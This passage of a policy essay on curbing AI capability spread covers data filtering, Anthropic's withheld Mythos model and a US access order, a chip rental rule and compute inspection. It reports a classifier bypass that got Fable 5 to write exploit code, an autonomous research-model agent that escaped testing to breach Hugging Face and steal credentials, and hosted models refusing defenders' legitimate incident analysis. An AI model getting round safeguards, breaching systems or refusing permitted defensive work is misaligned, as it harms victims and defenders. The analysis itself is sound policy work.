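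Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence. While training on filtered text, they regularly pushed the model away from predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the further training needed to undo the effect from 0.1 million tokens to 2.09 million, a factor of 20. In their smallest model the factor was only three, so the method may work better in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text they used to train the largest model.

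| Experiment | Largest model | What the researchers removed | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text on dual-use biology | Resistance tested up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | 13 times as much as after forgetting |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47–79 of computing |
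| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents, with active suppression | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone |

The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable, because each group used different models and defined recovery differently. All four experiments found that filtering from the start affected what the model could do. But filtering out only some of the relevant text may achieve nothing, apparently because a model can learn much the same from half the text. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction.

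Filtering also does not prevent a model from using material that someone supplies with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer with each one. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Another technique, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, made models worse at using the passages. But none of the defences they tested held up against further training combined with supplied material.

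The researchers point out that if someone can find the relevant passage, the model may add little, because the person could read it themselves. That is true of their questions, which they designed to be easy for a non-expert who had the passage. But a real project would also involve passages that a novice could not understand. A model with good reading comprehension but no knowledge of virology might still be a great help with those, and the experiment did not measure that.

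Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking depends on both specialist facts and programming, which developers want their models to learn from as much material as possible. The small effect of Moonshot's removal fits this explanation, though the removal also came late in training, which would also explain the small effect.

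It is hard to say how well these results would carry over to the most concerning models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Three of the four studies found that some effects of filtering or suppression grew with model size. But a much larger model might also be better at inferring what its developer left out from hints in the remaining text.

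## Claude Mythos: what withholding a model buys

A developer that does not trust such defences can keep the weights and choose who uses the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

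Anthropic gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them free use worth up to $100 million so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other companies would have a similar model within 6 to 12 months and might release it without adequate safeguards. Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

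### Two versions, and an order to withdraw both

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A developer can offer two versions like this only while it hosts the model.

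Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both versions. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone but kept its other models available.

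The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because a letter from the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7.

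On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

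*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic replaced its own partner scheme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

### Why the order worked on a hosted model

Anthropic had disabled both versions by midnight. It could do so because a hosted model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Here the servers were a chokepoint, and the government needed only one company's cooperation. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but anyone who had a copy could have kept using it.

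It is less clear that the order was lawful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt releases any technology, because the user never sees the weights, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

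Commerce could reply that users can extract part of a model's ability by distillation. But under the same rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

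Legal authority is therefore clearest for open-weight models, where an order would achieve least. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government can easily stop people from using a hosted model, but it may lack the legal authority to do so.

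### Who finds a substitute first

The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams it was meant for. Commey's model, used earlier to estimate who gains when a developer publishes weights, can also show who loses when a developer withholds them. In the model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a steady rate λ_S per year and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D. Adversaries can steal weights, use false accounts or distil a hosted model. A hospital usually won't do any of these, so it may well wait longer for a substitute.

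To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each would have a comparable model, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ per year, having the model from year T onwards is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Nobody knows T in advance, but for a group that finds substitutes at the rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). This gives:

value of access while the developer withholds the model = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

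The value rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate, λ_S, is greater than the defenders' rate, λ_D. At the baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of the value of having the model from the start, and defenders get 67%.

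Publishing the model gives both groups a capability they might otherwise lack. As before, each group's gain is the model's usefulness to it multiplied by e^(−λt), the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years. If the model is equally useful to both, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more. Commey gives two other cases in which adversaries gain more.

| Case, after one year | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | Gain for adversaries | Gain for defenders |
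|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Adversaries find substitutes slowly | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model five times as useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

These results measure access rather than harm. Restriction may still be the better policy even if it holds defenders back more than spies and organised gangs, because it also keeps the model from opportunists who would never have found a substitute. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one doesn't limit that state, so the case for withholding depends on whether the misuse it prevents by everyone else outweighs the help that defenders lose.

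### Winning the race within a head start

Glasswing gave selected defenders the model immediately, but to protect anyone they still have to find the flaws, write the repairs and install them before adversaries get a comparable model. If the developer plans to publish the model eventually, the defenders also have to finish before it is published.

Suppose defenders complete this work at a rate μ per year and the head start lasts τ years. At any moment t, the chance per unit of time that they are just finishing is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole head start gives:

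chance of success = [μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends.

In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5 and λ_S is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. The first part is 0.5/4.5, or one in nine. With a one-year head start, the second part is about 0.99, so defenders succeed about 11% of the time. A longer head start hardly helps, because it can't raise the chance above one in nine. If defenders worked twice as fast, a one-year head start would give them about a 20% chance.

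Delay helps more when defenders are quick. With Commey's baseline rates, 2.5 for selected defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. The formula describes a single typical deployment, though. In practice, some organisations would finish in a week and others never would, and attackers would look for those that hadn't.

### Four policies and no measured inputs

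Commey then compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish the weights immediately with default safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is the benefit people get from the model, minus the harm, minus a one-time penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. Harm rises disproportionately as the adversaries' lead grows.

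Under the model's assumptions, sophisticated attackers will remove default safeguards, but the safeguards still prevent 62% of misuse by opportunists. They also make defenders 13% less effective. Safeguards can therefore be worth including even if an expert can remove them.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy scored best in each. He repeated this with wider and narrower ranges for every input.

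| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they changed a great deal when he chose others. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations with the narrow ranges, about a quarter of its share with the wide ones. Within the main ranges, it won 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

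The baseline also favours publication because it assumes that publishing weights with safeguards brings more than four times the general benefit of controlled access. Commey varies the size of this advantage but keeps the policies in the same order of benefit, which he acknowledges is the model's most important structural assumption. With the baseline inputs, the best policy is to publish with safeguards after a head start of 1.72 years. He warns against treating that as a recommendation, partly because the model allowed no head start longer than two years.

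Nobody has measured the most important inputs: how long adversaries or defenders take to find an adequate substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from people who could act only with public weights. Release lag does not provide these figures, because it measures when models come out rather than when a particular group can use one. The equations are still useful for checking arguments. Anyone who says that withholding Mythos protected the public is assuming either that adversaries were slower than defenders or that opportunists were the main danger, and should say which.

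### The Hugging Face breach

Another unmeasured input is how often the safeguards on hosted models hinder legitimate defenders. One well-documented example is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

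The company's security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

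Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had refused. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a later account identified them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, Anthropic's decision to block many harmless requests may have contributed to the refusals, and the stricter classifier it added after the June order may have made them more likely. This is only a guess, since nobody has published a test of the same requests with the older classifier.

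Fortune (2026) reported that the use of a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack itself. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models had carried out the attack, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). According to Commey's summary of OpenAI's later investigation, the main cause was an internal research model that the company had been testing with reduced safeguards. The public had no access to that model, so withholding a model does not protect outsiders if the developer cannot contain it during testing.

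The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can stop a legitimate defender in the middle of an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to do the work instead. Whether an open-weight model can substitute for a closed one depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than the best closed models but could still make sense of an attacker's log.

One case cannot show how often such refusals happen or how much damage they cause. It also does not establish that the team needed GLM-5.2 in particular, because nobody ran another model without safeguards on the same evidence. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, which most victims of an attack lack. The company said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they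 need one.

That model does not have to be public. Commey suggests that operators of critical systems could keep a privately supplied model on their own machines, or providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. Anthropic's October scheme is a step towards the second option, because its classifiers block fewer requests from approved professionals. But these professionals still have to send their evidence to Anthropic, and a company that has not applied before an attack may not get approval in time.

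### What the months are for

Delaying the spread of nuclear technology gave governments time to reach agreements that could keep working after it had spread. According to Kemp, most states were capable of building basic centrifuges by the end of the 1980s. By then most governments had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, so inspectors would usually be able to visit a new enrichment plant. Agreed limits could also maintain a delay, as they did with Iran, whose breakout time stayed at one year for as long as it kept to the 2015 limits.

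Withholding an AI model cannot achieve the same thing, because inspectors could not account for the copies of a comparable model that someone else published. The delay also ends even if everyone keeps their promises, as Helen Toner explained in April 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but reproducing a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A policy to stop terrorists from getting help with a weapon has to control that fixed level, so it has to cover more people and computers every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

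The contrast with nuclear technology is slightly overstated, because centrifuges also became easier to build. But that took decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. Toner says that an AI capability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner therefore wants to use the delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to adapt. She supports keeping the newest models private for months or years, but opposes trying to do so indefinitely, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective. Better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do would give defenders more time without restricting anyone. Defenders could use that time to plan for recovery from large attacks, prepare for pandemics and help power and water companies improve their security. Toner admits this approach might fail if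 AI improves very quickly or someone discovers a way to make public models much better at hacking.

Glasswing is a test of whether defenders can use such a delay. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software. By 22 May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and had confirmation that the maintainers had fixed 97, or about 6%.

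These figures give a rough idea of the chances in Commey's race. If Anthropic had sent every report on 7 April, fixing 6% in just over six weeks would correspond to a repair rate of about 0.5 a year, the same as in his pessimistic example. Anthropic probably sent many of them later, so the true rate may have been nearer 1. Anthropic's estimate that rivals would have similar models in 6 to 12 months suggests an adversary rate of about 1.33 a year, if attackers could use those models immediately. Maintainers would then have a 27% chance (0.5/1.83) of fixing a given flaw first at the lower repair rate, and a 43% chance (1/2.33) at the higher one.

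The calculation leaves out two things that help defenders, which are that attackers would still have to find the same flaws and that maintainers may have repaired the most dangerous ones first. It also leaves out the time users take to install a repair, which can be long. Still, it suggests that adding maintainers may help more than withholding the model for longer. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can also use the model to write repairs, and in June Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

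Glasswing's reach was also limited. After the June expansion it included about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 were well chosen, since a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But a small water company also has to secure its own passwords, old machines and badly configured networks, and a software maker cannot do that for it. In July the White House set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to check reports of flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who can act on them. Its announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone was making repairs.

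Delay also has drawbacks while defenders prepare. Lawfare points out that it keeps useful innovations from the public, makes a developer's claims about its model harder to verify, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. These drawbacks are easier to justify if flaws are actually being fixed. A developer that withholds a model could therefore publish how many flaws it has found, how many have been fixed, and how long the fixes took to reach users.

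## The November 2026 chip rule: controlling the hardware

Running a published model takes a computer, and training the next one takes far more of them. Governments cannot recall a published file, but they can still restrict the hardware. The United States already limited sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and on 19 November 2026 it began to limit rentals as well.

### Chips and uranium

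Proposals for controlling AI usually treat advanced chips as the counterpart to fissile material. Few companies can make them. The factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of the best chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and inspectors can count them. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from non-members. She notes the objection, also made to the nuclear regime, that such a club could deepen the division between rich and poor countries.

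The comparison between AI chips and nuclear technology fails in several ways. The same chip can train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or recommend videos, while bomb-grade uranium has few civilian uses. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells millions of them a year, whereas the 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges.

Chips, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can also be used again. A developer with too few chips can make up for some of the shortage by running them longer, since 1,000 chips running for ten months do roughly the work of 10,000 running for one. Waiting doesn't turn 2.5 kilograms of uranium into 25. The amount of computing needed for a given result also keeps falling, while the physics of a bomb stays the same.

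For open weights, the most important difference between fissile material and chips is that every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a model can be copied without the chips that trained it. A state that wants ten bombs needs roughly ten times the uranium for one, but a developer can train a model once and ten million people can have copies.

### What the rule requires

American export controls already required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to a Chinese company, but the company could rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was outside the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

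Chinese developers appear to have used this gap. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had gained access to servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly to train its models (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Hess reported in early November that the company was looking for chips to rent in Europe (*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

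Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

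The rule also reaches chips that are already abroad. An operator that later takes on such a customer needs a licence, and an operator that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat works only if the operator wants to buy more American chips, much as a nuclear supplier has influence only while its customer still needs fuel. The rule separately requires licences for sending chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop them from being diverted, with an exception for American companies.

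Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a large amount of computing at 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 758 H200s.

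The same document removed the Biden administration's January 2025 export classification for AI model weights, which the government had never enforced. The removal did not affect open models, because the classification had excluded published weights.

Congress may tighten the controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that legislators plan to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The US government currently allows the H200, a chip from the previous generation, into China case by case.

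### Training the next open model

The rule affects training most. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in just under two months. An H800 has the same score as an H200, so that run used 2.7 times the computing power the threshold allows. At the limit of 758 chips, it would have taken about five months. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than four years to train and would be obsolete by then.

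A developer would find it hard to avoid the limit by splitting the run among several small sites. Computers training one model must keep exchanging results, and the rule counts sites networked to work as a unit as one data centre.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources. Moonshot may also keep some of that computing, since the data centres it rents from can apply for licences or keep what they supply below the threshold.

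A longer interval between releases would increase the release lag even if each new model came out as close to the best closed one as before. Suppose a model is three months behind when it comes out and falls another month behind every month. With a release every six months, the lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six, while with a release every twelve months, it ranges from three to fifteen and averages nine. The lag of the best open model from any company would grow by less, because other developers would publish in the meantime.

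Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies, and says the chip rule could postpone the release to 2027. Chip controls and these safeguards probably work best together, because a developer short of chips has more reason to try distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip limits by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of American models.

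### Running a published model

One stated purpose of the rule is to limit the "training or running" of advanced models, but its threshold hardly restricts running them because a finished model needs so little hardware. As earlier, the table assumes sixteen chips for Kimi K3 and two for the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash.

| Task | Chips | Share of the rule's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 | 270% |
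| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | 16 | 2.1% |
| Running one copy of GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 | 0.3% |

A data centre could run 47 copies of K3 or 378 copies of Flash for Chinese companies without a licence under this part of the rule. Independent copies do not have to exchange results, so a customer could spread them over separate sites more easily than a training run. The limit on remote access does not cover customers from most of the world, so a criminal group in Paris or Lagos can rent sixteen chips as easily as before.

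Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, the supply of rented chips might be one. A government could require hosting companies to identify anyone who rents a sixteen-chip cluster, though thousands of legitimate customers rent clusters of that size. In Commey's view, an actor has effective access to such a model only once it has both the weights and the complements, so these checks could delay some attackers.

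For a small derivative model, there may be no hardware chokepoint. OpenAI says the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A government that wanted to stop people from running it would have to control ordinary computers. Altering a small model can also take little computing power. Maiwald and colleagues needed less than a day on one data-centre chip to restore what filtering had removed from their protein models.

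A chip shortage makes it harder to run a model for many people at once. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscribers because demand had outgrown its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). A shortage affects an attacker who needs only one copy much less than it affects a company with millions of customers.

The shortage could encourage developers to publish. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can release the weights and let others host the model for a fee. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Money Network. Moonshot had also published the weights of earlier models, so the shortage was at most one of its reasons for publishing K3. But if chip controls did push a developer to publish a model instead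 of hosting it, they would slow its next model while making the current one harder to control.

### Why falling costs help both leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The developers with the most computing power can therefore stay ahead while the abilities their models had last year spread to everyone else.

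Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. A company with $10 million could afford it in about 6.6 years. By then, the company with $1 billion could train a model that would cost $100 billion today. The larger company would still be far ahead, but the smaller one would have the original ability, even if it is dangerous. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers, who will usually encounter new dangers first, should test for them and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available.

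Publication lets the smaller company skip the 6.6-year wait and pay only to run the model.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of ability halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a developer could have matched DeepSeek V3 within a year of its release using 758 chips for two months. A fixed threshold therefore restricts each level of ability only temporarily, although the newest models may continue to exceed the threshold.

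*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that small developers benefit this much. It finds that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 came from methods that help more as a training run gets larger, and that progress for small models has been much slower than earlier estimates implied. If so, better methods favour whoever has the most chips, and chip controls should limit training for longer, though they would not make a published model harder to run.

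The cost of using models has fallen even faster. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on various tests was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Some of the drop reflects competition and smaller profit margins, so hardware needs have probably fallen more slowly than prices. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, gives a more direct indication of hardware needs. The company says that a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times. At four bits per parameter, its file would be 375 gigabytes, compared with 1,000 to 1,500 for the larger models.

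The chip rule may make computing cheaper outside China, because keeping Chinese customers out of the market should lower prices for everyone else. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. It is too early to attribute a change this small to the rule.

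### Inspecting computing sites

Export controls depend on companies knowing their customers. Some researchers have proposed checking the computing sites themselves, as nuclear inspectors check enrichment plants. This is harder with chips because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but they can't tell what a chip has been computing by looking at it.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part way round this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large number in secret. The design aims to keep models and data confidential, and deliberately excludes consumer devices.

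Inspectors could detect a large training run without examining every chip. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Snapshots from 44 chips chosen at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one from the run. If the owner used only 16 chips to run a copy of K3, the same sample would have about a 7% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 2,500 snapshots. Because K3 is public, inspectors would then also have to show that the owner was using it for something forbidden.

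The method also depends on finding the sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret data centres and training runs, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, whistleblowers and inspections. These should work best on very large sites. Each chip, with its share of the server, needs about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide, while 16 chips need about 21 kilowatts, which a small office building could supply.

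Chips could also report where they are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way of confirming the location of exported AI chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers the effort to add such measures to the defence bill. Location data would help detect smuggling but would not reveal what a chip was computing. A country that bought the chips might also suspect that their American software did more than report their location.

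A successful inspection system could give governments reasonable confidence that nobody was secretly training a very large model. It could also require developers to declare large training runs in advance, so that governments could discuss whether to allow publication before there were any weights to copy. But inspections would not reveal how many copies of existing models there were. Inspectors could account for every chip in a data centre and still miss a portable drive in a desk there that held a complete copy of Kimi K3.

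## Which nonproliferation tools still work once weights are public

For each of the four nuclear and four AI cases, the table lists what spread easily, what stayed scarce, who could observe what was happening, and what anyone managed to reverse.

| Case | What people copied | What stayed scarce | Who could see it | What anyone reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Civil enrichment and reprocessing technology | A decision to build a bomb, and a tested weapon | Inspectors, allies and rivals | Nothing |
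| Livermore and South Africa | Knowledge of weapon design | Fissile material and practical skill | US intelligence in part, later inspectors | South Africa dismantled its bombs but kept the uranium |
| Khan network | Centrifuge and weapon designs | Working plants and skilled engineers | Western intelligence, mostly late | The United States removed Libya's centrifuge parts, but copies of the designs may survive |
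| Iran | Centrifuge designs | Weapons-grade uranium | Inspectors, until they lost access | Air strikes wrecked the known plants, but the engineers' knowledge remains |
| Kimi K3 | A finished model | Hardware and a way into the target | Moonshot, but only on its own servers | Nothing |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Finished models, trained with less dangerous material | The data and skill to restore what is missing | The developers, before release | Nothing |
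| Claude Mythos | Nothing, because Anthropic kept the weights | The model itself | Anthropic | Anthropic cut off access the same day and later restored it |
| November 2026 chip rule | Nothing, because nobody can copy a chip like a file | Large clusters for training | Exporters and data centres | Data centres may have to drop Chinese customers, who keep any model they have downloaded |

In every case of reversal, there was a physical object to remove or a server to switch off, but scattered copies of a file offer no such target. A nonproliferation tool has a close counterpart for AI if it can still do much the same job after the weights are published, a partial one if it works only before publication or only on some people, and none if it depends on something that published weights lack.

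### Control of material and secrecy

Control of fissile material has a partial counterpart in AI. In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI and argues that developers should protect them instead of giving them away. The comparison works well while one company holds the weights, because training is the most expensive step and a thief who takes the weights can skip it. After publication, computing hardware is the scarce input, and limits on chips slow the development of new models far more than they hinder anyone running the published one.

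Secrecy also works only partly. A developer can keep weights secret only until it publishes them, but it can keep some related things secret for longer. OpenAI, for example, never released the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous. A developer that leaves dangerous material out of a model's training can make the missing ability harder to restore by keeping that material private. This helps only if the material is hard to find elsewhere. The viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues restored were in a public database, and restoring them cost less than $100.

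### Export control and published weights

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, excludes unclassified software and technology from US export rules once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. If the government controlled a model's weights, a company would therefore need a licence to send them privately to a customer in Beijing, but could post them online for anyone to download without needing one.

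Under the condition about further dissemination, a model whose licence restricts who may pass it on might not count as published. But a licence does little to stop the people who most need restraining. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

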